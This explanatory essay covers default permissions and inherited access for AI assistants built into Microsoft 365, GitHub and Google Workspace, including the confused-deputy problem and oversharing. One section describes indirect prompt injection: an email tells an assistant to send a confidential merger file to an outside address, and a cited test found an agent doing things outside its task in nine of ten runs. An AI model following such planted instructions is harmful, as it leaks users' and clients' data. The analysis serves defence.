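# Default permissions for AI features built into existing software, and who bears the risk

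## What does it mean for an AI feature to inherit access?

An embedded AI feature is an assistant or agent that a vendor ships inside software its customers already use, such as an email program or a document suite. This existing product, the host application, already holds the organisation's messages, files and calendars. The feature can usually start work without a new grant of access because it inherits access, meaning that it uses permissions the signed-in user or the host application already had. This saves a lot of setup, but it also means that old decisions about who may open what, mostly made with human readers in mind, now govern a program that can search everything in seconds.

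Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, is an ordinary example. In a notice last revised on 15 June 2026, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that its Copilot app would be installed automatically between mid-June and mid-July on Windows computers that already had the desktop apps. The plan excluded the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, administrators who did not want the app had to clear a check box in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, which Microsoft warns readers not to confuse with the Microsoft 365 admin center.

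Suppose the computers belong to an accountancy firm. Microsoft is the vendor and the firm is the customer. The firm's data and settings are in its tenant, a separate space within Microsoft's cloud service, and the firm's administrator manages those settings. The user is the accountant who opens the laptop one morning and finds an assistant there. The data also names other people, such as clients whose tax returns are in shared folders or a job applicant whose CV is in somebody's inbox. These people have no say in the settings, and most will never learn that the assistant exists.

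### Four defaults

A default is the setting that applies when nobody at the customer organization has chosen one. "On by default" can refer to any of four settings, and a customer may accept one but object to another.

The most visible is whether the feature is on. People with the same app may not get the same features. According to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*, people without a paid Copilot licence lost the assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on 15 April 2026 but kept it in Outlook, where it can draw on their inbox and calendar.

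What the feature can read can change even when its on/off setting does not. From January 2026, Microsoft extended Copilot Chat in Outlook to entire inboxes, calendars and meetings (Microsoft, 2025). The same update also changed what the feature can do, bringing an "Agent Mode" to Word, Excel and PowerPoint that helps create content from web data and files the user refers to. Most of these changes needed no action from administrators. Reading and acting deserve separate decisions because a poor summary misleads one reader, while a bad edit to a shared spreadsheet misleads everyone who opens it afterwards.

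The last consideration is where the data goes, meaning which company's model processes the text and in which region. On 5 November 2026 Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, wrote that Copilot's option to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was off by default in the EU and the neighbouring EFTA states. Six days later Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reported that the option would be turned on by default in Britain. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells change-tracking tools, gives 9 December as the date for the same change for EU and EFTA tenants that have made no choice. As of 5 December the switch is scheduled but not yet in force. Anthropic acts here as a subprocessor, a company that processes a customer's personal data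 on the vendor's behalf. Adding a subprocessor need not give the assistant access to any more files, so a firm that has carefully reviewed its file permissions can still be surprised by the change.

### Acting as the user, or under its own account

The second default, what the feature can read, depends on whose permissions it uses. There are two basic arrangements.

Under delegated access, the feature acts as the signed-in user. Suppose Tom, one of the accountants, asks the assistant for a client's figures from last year. Tom's sign-in establishes his identity, but the assistant also needs its own permission to access the file store, such as Files.Read.All in Microsoft's system. Tom or an administrator can consent to this permission through a prompt. The resource owner can also preauthorise the app, in which case Tom sees no prompt, according to Microsoft's guide to permissions and consent.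 The assistant's request on Tom's behalf then succeeds only if the app has the permission and Tom is allowed to open the file.

Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an app that holds the Files.Read.All permission on behalf of a user named Tom. Despite the "All" in the permission's name, the app can read only the files Tom can already open, because he created them, because someone shared them with him or a group he belongs to, or because his role allows it. Under delegated access, an assistant can reach a file only if the app's permission covers it and the user may open it. Files.Read.All covers the whole organisation, so the assistant's reach equals the user's. Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves files on this basis. When one service has to call another to finish the job, Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" procedure passes along the user's identity, so that the roles stay with the user and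 never attach to the application.

A service identity is an account that belongs to the feature itself. An app can hold the same Files.Read.All permission through a service identity, with no user signed in, and can then read any file in the organisation. U no longer applies, so the reach is A. Only an administrator can consent to this. There are decent reasons to do so, because backups and overnight jobs have no user to act for, and some background services that connect outside data to Microsoft's cloud only work this way.

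A program with a service identity becomes a problem when it also answers questions from staff. The file store checks only the program's account, so any check on what the person asking should see has to come from the program's own code. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide assistant for developers that runs on enterprise credentials with access to proprietary source code. A developer with no access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents, and so can an intruder who has taken over that developer's account. In both cases, the assistant uses the authority it was built to have, and nobody needs to exploit a software flaw. Goel recommends returning to credentials limited to the user's own permissions, though this means more credentials to manage and an assistant that can do less by itself.

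### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known about this failure for decades. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

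Hardy then asks "Who is to blame?" and has trouble finding anyone. The code that wrote the debugging file "was correct" when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. The obvious fixes don't work either, because banning writes to that directory would block legitimate uses, and banning the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for each job. An update that adds an assistant to an old document suite can create the same situation, even when every component works as designed.

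Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a compact formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it;
3. U sends a request to D;
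4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

Let o be "read" and r the firm's salary database. A marketing employee has no access to the database, but the firm's assistant does, through a service identity, because the personnel department also uses the assistant. The employee asks what the rest of the team earns, and the assistant looks it up and answers. All four conditions hold whether the employee was snooping or just curious about what would happen.

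Small changes to the story change the result. If the head of payroll asks instead, the first condition fails and the request is normal work. If the assistant uses delegated access, the database rejects the marketing employee's request and the fourth condition fails. But if someone in personnel once saved a copy of the salaries in a folder that the whole company can open, the employee has permission to read that copy, and the assistant can reveal everyone's pay without being a confused deputy. This is called oversharing, which means that permissions let people open more than their work requires. Changing the assistant's identity does not fix it.

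The definition also needs care with programs that summarise restricted data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a salary file for which an organisation might let people see statistics but no individual entry. A program that computes average pay has to read every row, which the person asking is not allowed to do, so a literal reading of the four conditions would condemn it. Gallo avoids this by describing privileges as what a user is entitled to cause, so that the employee holds "obtain the average" even without "read the rows". This is manageable for a program that only computes averages, but much harder for an assistant that accepts any question in plain language, because somebody would have to write down in advance everything that each user may cause it to do.

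Gallo proposes that authority should never grow as a request passes from one program to the next. If C₀ is the authority the request starts with and Cᵢ is the authority at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ at every step, so no later step can use a privilege missing from C₀. The marketing employee's request starts without access to the salary database, so no later program can supply it. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the links between steps, and Gallo leaves the engineering of those links to a companion design. The protection also depends on how much authority the request starts with. In Gallo's example, Bob may both read and write a book, but he begins a task with only the write privilege. If an assistant begins every task with access to everything its user can open, the rule provides little protection.

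### How much access one question needs

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should have only the access a task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in the first part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Their main reason was to limit damage, because a program with few privileges can do little harm when something goes wrong. Investigators also have fewer programs to check afterwards.

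An invented but plausible example shows how far inherited access departs from this. An employee can open 20,000 files, regularly uses 200 of them, and asks the assistant a question whose answer is in 5.

| Basis for access | Files within reach | Share of what the employee can open | Multiple of what the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for this question | 5 | 0.025% | 1 |
| Files the employee regularly uses | 200 | 1% | 40 |
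| Inherited access | 20,000 | 100% | 4,000 |

Inherited access gives the assistant 4,000 times as many files as it needs to answer the question. Vendors can fairly reply that nobody knows which 5 files matter until something has searched the rest. Restricting the assistant to the 200 familiar files would also defeat much of its purpose, because people tend to ask about things they can't find. The figure of 5 is therefore more useful for comparison than as an actual limit. Most of the access is there to make searching convenient, and a vendor could in principle let a program search an index widely but open only a few of the files it finds.

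The other principle from 1975 that bears on defaults is the fail-safe default, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system starts with no access, and someone has to justify each grant. They argue that if a system wrongly refuses access, somebody complains and the administrator fixes it, but if it wrongly allows access, everything appears to work and the error can last for years. Tom will quickly notice if an assistant can't find his file, but nobody will notice that it can read 19,995 files too many until that access causes harm.

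Someone gave the employee permission to open each of those files, so defenders of inherited access can say that it doesn't break this rule. But nobody made the same decision about the assistant. That difference would hardly matter if the assistant only ever did what the employee wanted.

### When the documents contain instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on in the same form, as text, so it does not always tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to older definitions that count any instruction found inside data as an attack, since users often do want an assistant to act on instructions in a document. They call prompt injection indirect when the agent follows instructions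 from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's aim. They call it direct when an authorised user's input conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's.

Indirect prompt injection is the kind that turns inherited access against the user. Suppose Tom asks for a summary of the morning's email, and a message from a stranger tells the assistant to find the file on a client's planned merger and send its contents to an outside address. Gallo's four conditions fit once the stranger takes the place of U: the stranger may not read the merger file; the assistant, acting as Tom, may; the request arrives in the body of an email; and if the assistant complies, it has used Tom's authority for someone who has none. Delegated access stopped the salary leak but doesn't help here, because the file store checks whether Tom may open the file, and he may. *Authorization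 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, and notes that an inbox is both something the assistant reads and a source of hostile instructions.

Hardy's problem was easier than the one an AI assistant poses. The dangerous input at Tymshare was a file name, entered in a field meant for file names by someone with an account on the system, and an engineer could list the places where the compiler opened a file. Any sentence in any document an assistant reads may influence what it does next, and anyone with an email address can send it a document. Hardy's eventual solution was to have the program specify which authority it was using for each operation. To do the same, an assistant would have to identify which piece of text prompted each of its actions. Siu and colleagues note that this information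 is not explicitly available and has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Ordinary permissions do not solve this problem because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, a permission such as "files.read" does not record the task's purpose, the documents it concerns or the people who may receive the result.

In a small test of the mechanism, Goel had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 work through files that contained planted instructions. In nine of ten runs, the agent did things outside its task. This is weak evidence of how often today's products fail, because the test was small and used a bare-bones agent on a model that OpenAI has since replaced. But it does show that causing the failure takes no great skill.

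How much harm an injected instruction can do also depends on the other defaults. The stranger's email is most dangerous when the assistant can both read the merger file and send messages outside the firm. If the assistant can't send messages, or needs Tom's approval to send them, the email may still spoil the summary, but the easiest way to leak the merger file is gone.

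## Who decides whether the feature is on, and who can change that later?

The vendor decides whether a new AI feature is on or off by default, and an administrator at the customer can usually change that later. Settings that nobody at the customer has touched are the difficult cases. GitHub and Microsoft have both changed how they handle these settings since late 2025, so a feature could have been off one month and on the next without the customer doing anything.

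### The chain of decision

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where software teams store and review code, has unusually detailed rules about who can turn AI features on or off. Its assistant, GitHub Copilot, writes and reviews code and is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A large customer has one "enterprise" account containing several "organisations", often one for each division or product team.

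For most settings, GitHub lets the enterprise administrator turn a feature on, turn it off or leave the choice to the organisations. If the administrator turns it on or off, the owner of an organisation can't override that decision. Developers can ignore a feature, but they can't switch on one that an administrator or owner has switched off. GitHub also cancels a developer's personal Copilot plan when an employer adds them to a company plan.

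Under the default policies that GitHub introduced in 2026, the chain works like this:

1. If the enterprise administrator has turned a feature on or off, that choice applies.
2. If the enterprise has left the choice to its organisations, and the organisation's owner has made one, the owner's choice applies.
3. If nobody has chosen, the feature is "unconfigured" and takes the value of a general default policy, which administrators can change.
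4. If nobody has changed the general policy either, it keeps the value GitHub gave it, which is "enabled".

At the fourth step, the decision returns to the vendor. This can happen even to a customer whose administrator has configured every model on the list, because each new model starts out unconfigured, according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*.

A single customer can also have conflicting settings. If a developer has licences from two organisations with different settings, GitHub applies the less restrictive one for all but the more sensitive features, and the developer then has the feature everywhere. Suppose a bank's payments team has turned a feature off, while its research team has never opened the settings page. On a plain reading of the rules, an engineer who works for both teams gets the feature, because leaving the setting unchanged counts as allowing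 it. For a few settings, GitHub applies the more restrictive choice instead. For example, Copilot can index code stored outside GitHub only if every organisation involved has explicitly agreed.

Customers cannot control some models. GitHub's *Learning about new features and models* describes "utility models", which run background features and which an enterprise cannot disable. GitHub advises monitoring them for compliance. GitHub also automatically enables a "base model", used when no other model is on, within 60 days of choosing it.

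### GitHub Copilot, from November 2025

In November 2025 GitHub began disabling features by default if an enterprise had not configured them. This fixed a fault that sometimes let organisations within the enterprise turn on such features. GitHub explained that policies should stay restricted until the enterprise administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them. It did not change the setting for organisations that had already turned a feature on, to avoid disrupting people's work.

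The following July, GitHub announced nearly the reverse for AI models. Administrators had been turning on each new model by hand. According to GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, generally available models (full releases, not previews) would be on by default for customers on the two company plans. Administrators had 28 days to opt out before the policy took effect on 26 August 2026. The change also covered existing models that nobody had configured, but models an administrator had deliberately enabled or disabled kept their settings.

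GitHub then enforced the policy gradually until 1 September, reaching different customers on different days. In the same announcement, *Global model policy generally available*, GitHub said it was considering requiring administrators to choose the general policy themselves, so that each policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". Critics of the new default were asking for something similar.

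Some models stay off regardless of the general policy. GitHub excludes previews, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Kimi) and models that its own data-retention agreement does not cover. When Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in November, GitHub (2026) told company administrators that they would have to turn the model on themselves and that it requires data retention.

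On 28 August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would wait until at least 28 September to merge Copilot's web chat, mobile chat and cloud agent, which carries out coding tasks by itself. A single policy would replace the existing three, and the merged product would be on by default. GitHub would also keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. Customers could opt out, but they would then lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

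*Copilot-Umbau* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, singled out the longer retention for data-protection officers' attention because it was in the small print of a notice about "policies and billing". hyrax.dev, a software vendor's blog, advised legal teams to look for compliance documents that still promised the 28-day limit. The merger shows a weakness in any promise to respect earlier choices, because a customer may have accepted chat and refused the agent, and a single switch can't record both.

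On 24 September GitHub extended default enablement from models to features. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) gives the fullest account of the announcement. Administrators again had 28 days, this time until 22 October, to choose "Enabled", "Disabled" or "Let organizations decide". After that, any current or future generally available feature that nobody had configured would follow the general policy. Previews remained opt-in, and GitHub promised to keep explicit choices, including those made about a preview that later became generally available. A banner on the settings page showed administrators how many of their policies were still unconfigured.

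The most consequential of these features is the connection to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking an AI system to other programs and data. Each link runs through an "MCP server". The policy permits these links, but somebody still has to set one up. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a consultancy's blog post, calls this the setting with the most reach and the one its staff would never leave to a default. Oddly, GitHub asks for explicit consent when another company will retain the data, but accepts silence when the assistant may gain access to new systems, even though that change can expose much more.

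The date when the October change reached customers is less certain. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) described the rollout as gradual, and found that on 22 October GitHub's documentation still listed the feature policy as not currently active. Three days later, GitHub still said that the models policy was active and that the feature policy "will become active soon". The announcement therefore establishes the plan and its starting date, but an administrator has to check the account itself to know whether MCP is on.

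### Microsoft's switch for Claude

Microsoft's changes concern a different default, which determines which company's model processes the text. Microsoft first offered Claude in Microsoft 365 in September 2025. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* recounts that Microsoft's customer agreements and data-residency commitments did not then apply to Claude, and that customers had to opt in to Anthropic's own terms.

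Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought Claude under Microsoft's data-protection terms. A new switch appeared in the admin centre on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026. Microsoft turned it on by default for most commercial customers and off by default in the EU, the EFTA states and the UK. Government clouds did not get the switch. Office 365 IT Pros suggests that Europe was different because Anthropic probably processed the data in the United States, outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

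The new switch also reset customers' earlier choices. European and British customers who had agreed to the earlier arrangement had to agree again, which Office 365 IT Pros considered reasonable because the terms had changed. Elsewhere, the new switch was on by default, and Microsoft announced no exemption for customers who had left the old option off. The same reasoning would have supported asking these customers too, since they had never agreed to either set of terms.

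Microsoft also added a separate setting that allows Claude only inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and turned it on by default for EU, EFTA and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026, so Claude was not off by default everywhere in Europe. The processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary. Suppose our accountancy firm has had a tenant in Dublin since 2019 and opens a second for a new business in April 2026. An administrator who checks the main switch will find it off in both, but in the new tenant Excel and PowerPoint may have been sending text to Claude from the first day. For older tenants, Microsoft referred administrators to the notices in its Message Center.

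Microsoft is due to switch Claude on in Copilot in the EU and EFTA on 9 December for every user in a tenant where nobody has made a selection, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). If an administrator has explicitly disabled Claude or allowed it only for certain groups, that setting will not change. Administrators can still turn Claude off afterwards. Microsoft will also retire the option to allow Claude only in the Microsoft 365 apps, a middle position that some customers may have chosen on purpose.

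The firm in Dublin therefore has to explicitly choose "off", even though the setting is already off. Until someone does, the setting follows Microsoft's default and will change when Microsoft changes that default. Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, described the setting as off in a post but did not mention there that it would change. Administrators who read only that post would reasonably have concluded that they didn't need to do anything.

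Lamanna promised that organisations in the EU and EFTA will be able to use Claude with processing inside the EU Data Boundary "by the end of 2026". According to Topedia Blog, the move will start in December. It may therefore not be complete on the 9th, so customers with strict rules about data location should confirm that it is before relying on it. Advanced models that require Anthropic to retain data, such as Claude Fable 5, have a separate switch that stays off, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover the data Anthropic stores for these models.

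British organisations are in a worse position than those in the EU and EFTA because Lamanna's commitment doesn't cover them, although Constantin reported that Claude will be turned on by default in Britain on the same day. Microsoft warned in January that neither the EU Data Boundary nor its commitments to process data within particular countries covered Claude. A British customer therefore can't assume that its text will stay in the UK or Europe unless Microsoft has told it so.

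### When the vendor asks the user

Google sets different defaults in some regions. The "smart features" in its Workspace apps Gmail, Chat and Meet use people's messages for things like suggested replies and summary cards. Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, in a version from September 2025, says the settings for these features are off by default for customers based in Europe or Japan. If the administrator there doesn't choose, Gmail asks users to choose in a pop-up. A second setting controls whether other Google products, such as Maps, may use the same data.

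An administrator can turn the features on for everyone, and users can later turn them off for themselves. Leaving the boxes unticked doesn't block the features, because each user then decides. User choice protects an employee who doesn't want a program reading her mail, but it is less useful to an employer that wants to keep all client correspondence from being used this way. The employee can also decide only for herself, although other people wrote some of the messages.

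| Change | Notice | If nobody chooses | Who can refuse | What happens to an earlier refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot models, from 26 August 2026 | 28 days | On | Enterprise administrator, or organisation owner if allowed | Kept |
| GitHub Copilot features, scheduled from 22 October 2026 | 28 days | On | Enterprise administrator, or organisation owner if allowed | Kept |
| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, most countries, 7 January 2026 | 30 days | On | Administrator | A new switch replaced the old one |
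| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, EU and EFTA, scheduled for 9 December 2026 | About four weeks | On | Administrator | Kept |
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, Europe and Japan | No change scheduled | Google asks the user | User | User can change it at any time |

Four weeks is enough time to change a setting, but many companies would struggle to review a new subprocessor or consult a works council in that time. EU data-protection law gives customers a chance to object to a new subprocessor, but objecting does not itself change the setting.

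### The case for switching things on

Vendors give two main reasons for these defaults: people get better tools sooner, and administrators have less to do. For the first, Lamanna argues that AI develops quickly and that the best model for a task can change. The current version of GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* gives both reasons, saying that users benefit from the latest models "without the need for administrator intervention".

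Leaving the general default on saves the customer work. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models leaving Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026, six of them on 14 December. If the default is on, GitHub enables most of the suggested replacements automatically. If the customer has turned it off, someone has to approve each replacement before the old model is retired, or developers will lose a model they rely on and have no replacement.

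KBY Technologies regards this as a trap, because the customers most likely to have turned the default off are those that reviewed the tools properly, and they now have the most work. That seems right, but some customers who kept the default will have work to do too. Claude Fable 5 is among the models leaving on 14 December, and GitHub leaves its suggested replacement, Fable 5.2, off for everyone. A team that depends on Fable will need an administrator to turn on the replacement, whatever the company's general policy.

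Convective objects to the lack of accountability, writing that "a default that flips on by itself is a change nobody reviewed". Convective sells help with such reviews, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. Somebody at the vendor presumably did review the change with the average customer in mind, but nobody there knows that a particular customer keeps medical records in its code repository, or promised a client last year that no new company would see its files. Makhana Mornings adds that the person who needs a feature is often not the person with authority to approve it, and recommends recording both.

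On 17 November GitHub added two models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, which are on by default for company customers and billed by use. For those customers, the default therefore also determines whether staff can start running up a new charge.

### How many people change a default?

The vendor's default setting matters because the evidence suggests that many customers don't go through their settings and choose what they want. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of the employees enrolled this way, 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees with similar service who had had to sign up, though both groups were free to join or leave.

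Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked three groups of people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, 82% stayed donors when that was the default, and 79% said yes when they had to choose without a default. This suggests that the opt-in result understated how many people were willing to donate. AI features might not show the same pattern, but requiring administrators to choose would at least show what they want, which a default of "on" or "off" does not.

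*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means that a default moved the outcome by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A common conversion, exp(πd/√3), turns this into an odds ratio of about 3.4. If 20 out of 100 customers would turn a feature on themselves, the odds are 0.25. Having the feature on from the start would raise the odds to about 0.86, so roughly 46 customers would end up with it. The ends of the confidence interval give 40 and 53 customers.

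In this invented example, the vendor more than doubles the number of customers using the feature without persuading anyone. But the studies' results varied widely, and a few found no effect or the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or felt they already had what was on offer.

The closest evidence about software is informal. Spool (2011), in *Do Users Change Their Settings?*, reported on settings files collected from Microsoft Word users, fewer than 5% of whom had changed any setting. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, and users assumed Microsoft had a good reason. Spool learned that it was off only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros.

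None of these people were administrators. The effect ought to be weaker among administrators, perhaps much weaker, because they are paid to look at settings and receive notices when they change. But an administrator deals with hundreds of settings from dozens of vendors, and one missed notice leaves thousands of employees with the default. GitHub could help settle the question by publishing the total number of policies its customers had left unconfigured, since its banner already counted them for each customer before the October date. That total would be better evidence about AI features than any number of pension studies.

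### The Australian case

Consumers have no administrator, and a default can also raise the price they pay. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over how it had added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions. The annual price had risen from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

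According to the ACCC, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers saw a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, only if they began to cancel. The ACCC alleged that leaving this plan out of what Microsoft told subscribers was misleading. It did not ask the court to rule that a vendor may never bundle an assistant into an existing product.

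Microsoft apologised to subscribers in November 2025, conceded that it could have been clearer about the Classic plan, and offered refunds to those who switched to it. The court had not ruled on the allegations by then. The case covers household subscriptions, so it does not directly help the accountancy firm. But a GitHub administrator who has been told to accept the merged Copilot or lose it on the website would recognise the complaint, although GitHub stated the choice openly and had no equivalent of the Classic plan to disclose.

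## What happens when an assistant uses a person's access exactly as designed?

If a confidential file is overshared, an assistant can reveal it even when there is no attacker or software fault. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good case to study because Microsoft publishes Copilot's retrieval rules and independent consultants test them.

### From question to answer

Suppose Tom, the accountant, has a pay review coming up and asks Copilot how the firm sets salaries at his grade. Microsoft's architecture guide and Microsoft's page on semantic indexing describe what happens next:

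1. The app sends Tom's question to Copilot.
2. Copilot searches his mail, chats and files through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft 365 programs to a tenant's data. It retrieves only items that Tom has permission to see.
3. Copilot adds the relevant text to the question, a step called "grounding", and sends both to a language model.
4. The model writes an answer, and Copilot consults Graph again for post-processing.
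5. Copilot returns the answer to the app and stores the exchange in Tom's chat history.

The permission check happens in the second step, before the model receives any text. This is sensible because nobody can trick a model into revealing minutes it never received. But no later step checks whether Tom needs the material for his job.

The search also matches text by meaning, not only by keyword. It uses a semantic index, which stores text as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings are close together. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's work also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". One index covers text files across the tenant's SharePoint, where organisations keep shared files in separate "sites". Another covers each user's own mailbox and the documents they work on. Microsoft builds these indexes automatically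 and adds new shared documents daily. Administrators can exclude particular sites but can't turn semantic indexing off.

### Which permissions count

Copilot uses delegated access. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, a user must have "at least view permissions" for the data Copilot retrieves for them. Tom can meet that requirement for a file without knowing that it exists.

A company-wide sharing link lets everyone in the company who has it open the file, but Copilot finds the file only for people who have used the link. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a test with a document about an invented camera, shared through such a link. From a second account, Copilot found nothing about the camera until that account had opened the link, after which it found the document and cited it.

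Sensitivity labels add another layer. These are tags such as "Confidential" that a customer defines and attaches to files and emails. A label may also encrypt the file and set "usage rights", which specify what each reader may do with it. The two that matter most here are VIEW, the right to read, and EXTRACT, the right to copy text out. Microsoft's compliance guidance gives these results:

| The file Tom may open | What Copilot can do with it |
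|---|---|
| No label | Use the text |
| Label without encryption | Use the text, unless the customer has a policy that blocks it |
| Encrypted, with VIEW and EXTRACT | Use the text |
| Encrypted, with VIEW only | Give Tom a link, but no summary |
| Encrypted with permissions its author chose | Usually nothing until Tom opens it or names it in his prompt, and then only if he has EXTRACT |
| Protected by Double Key Encryption, meant for the most sensitive data | Nothing |

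A "Confidential" label alone therefore does not stop Copilot from summarising a file. Encryption may not either, because when an administrator creates an encrypting label, Microsoft preselects the "Editor" permission level, which includes EXTRACT. An administrator who wants people to read a file without Copilot summarising it has to choose a narrower level. Labelling the whole site doesn't solve this, because its files do not inherit the label.

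There are exceptions in the other direction too. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the reader lacks the EXTRACT permission, unless the customer has set up data loss prevention there. Channel Agent, which answers questions in shared Teams channels, checks the permissions of the person asking but not everyone else's, so it may summarise a file for colleagues who can't open it. Microsoft warns the person asking that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that caused its software to break one of these rules.

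### How files become open to everyone

Microsoft launched Copilot in March 2023 into tenants that were not ready for it. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and old sites were everywhere. Most of this disorder came from ordinary work. Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, says internal oversharing usually stems from configuration, not bad intentions.

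Organisation-wide sites are one common source of overly broad access. Whoever sets up a site can make it "public", which in SharePoint means open to everyone at the organisation. People can also grant access to a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which includes practically the whole staff, although its name sounds like a restriction.

Broad sharing links also widen access. If the default link works for the whole company, an employee who means to send a file to one colleague may share it with thousands. Microsoft advises SharePoint administrators to change the default from company-wide links to links for specific people. Some of this broad access therefore began with a default setting that nobody at the customer had thought about.

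Broken inheritance is harder to spot. A folder normally inherits its permissions from the site that contains it, but someone can give the folder its own. If the firm later restricts the site to the personnel department, that folder may stay open to everyone.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes employees who change jobs and keep their old access "for a while", and then the IT department forgets about it. Others save a file in whatever folder is convenient without checking who else can open it.

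### A salary file that nobody could find

Suppose that in 2021 a personnel manager at Tom's firm was planning an office move and saved a Word document called "Annex C" on the project's SharePoint site. The document listed all 400 employees with their grades and "remuneration". The site was open to the whole firm because everyone was moving. Then the project ended, the manager left and people stopped visiting the site.

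Tom could have opened Annex C at any time in the past five years, but to find it he would have had to know about the site or search for the right word. Now he asks Copilot about salaries at his grade. The semantic index matches "salaries" with "remuneration", Tom passes the permission check, and the answer includes what two of his colleagues earn, though he wasn't snooping. The firm may not find out, because its audit log records Copilot's search but not the question or answer. Investigators have to retrieve those with a separate tool.

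The number of people who come across the file in a year is about N × q × s, where N is the number with permission to open it, q is the share of them who look for information it contains, and s is the chance that their search brings it up.

| | N | q | s | People who see the file in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 400 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| With the assistant | 400 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 | 20 |

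In this example, the expected number of readers rises fiftyfold even though the permissions don't change. The values of q and s are invented, and the increase would be smaller at a firm whose staff already used SharePoint's search box heavily.

### Is an old permission consent to a new use?

Vendors say that the assistant reveals existing errors and grants no new access. Microsoft's architecture guide says Copilot has no "tenant-wide visibility", and Petri argues that Copilot "does not bypass security; it reflects it". This describes access accurately, since N is still 400 and a determined snoop could have found Annex C years ago. Vendors can add that ordinary search also improved over the years without anyone asking customers to renew their permissions. An embarrassing answer may even lead someone to restrict a file that would otherwise have stayed open.

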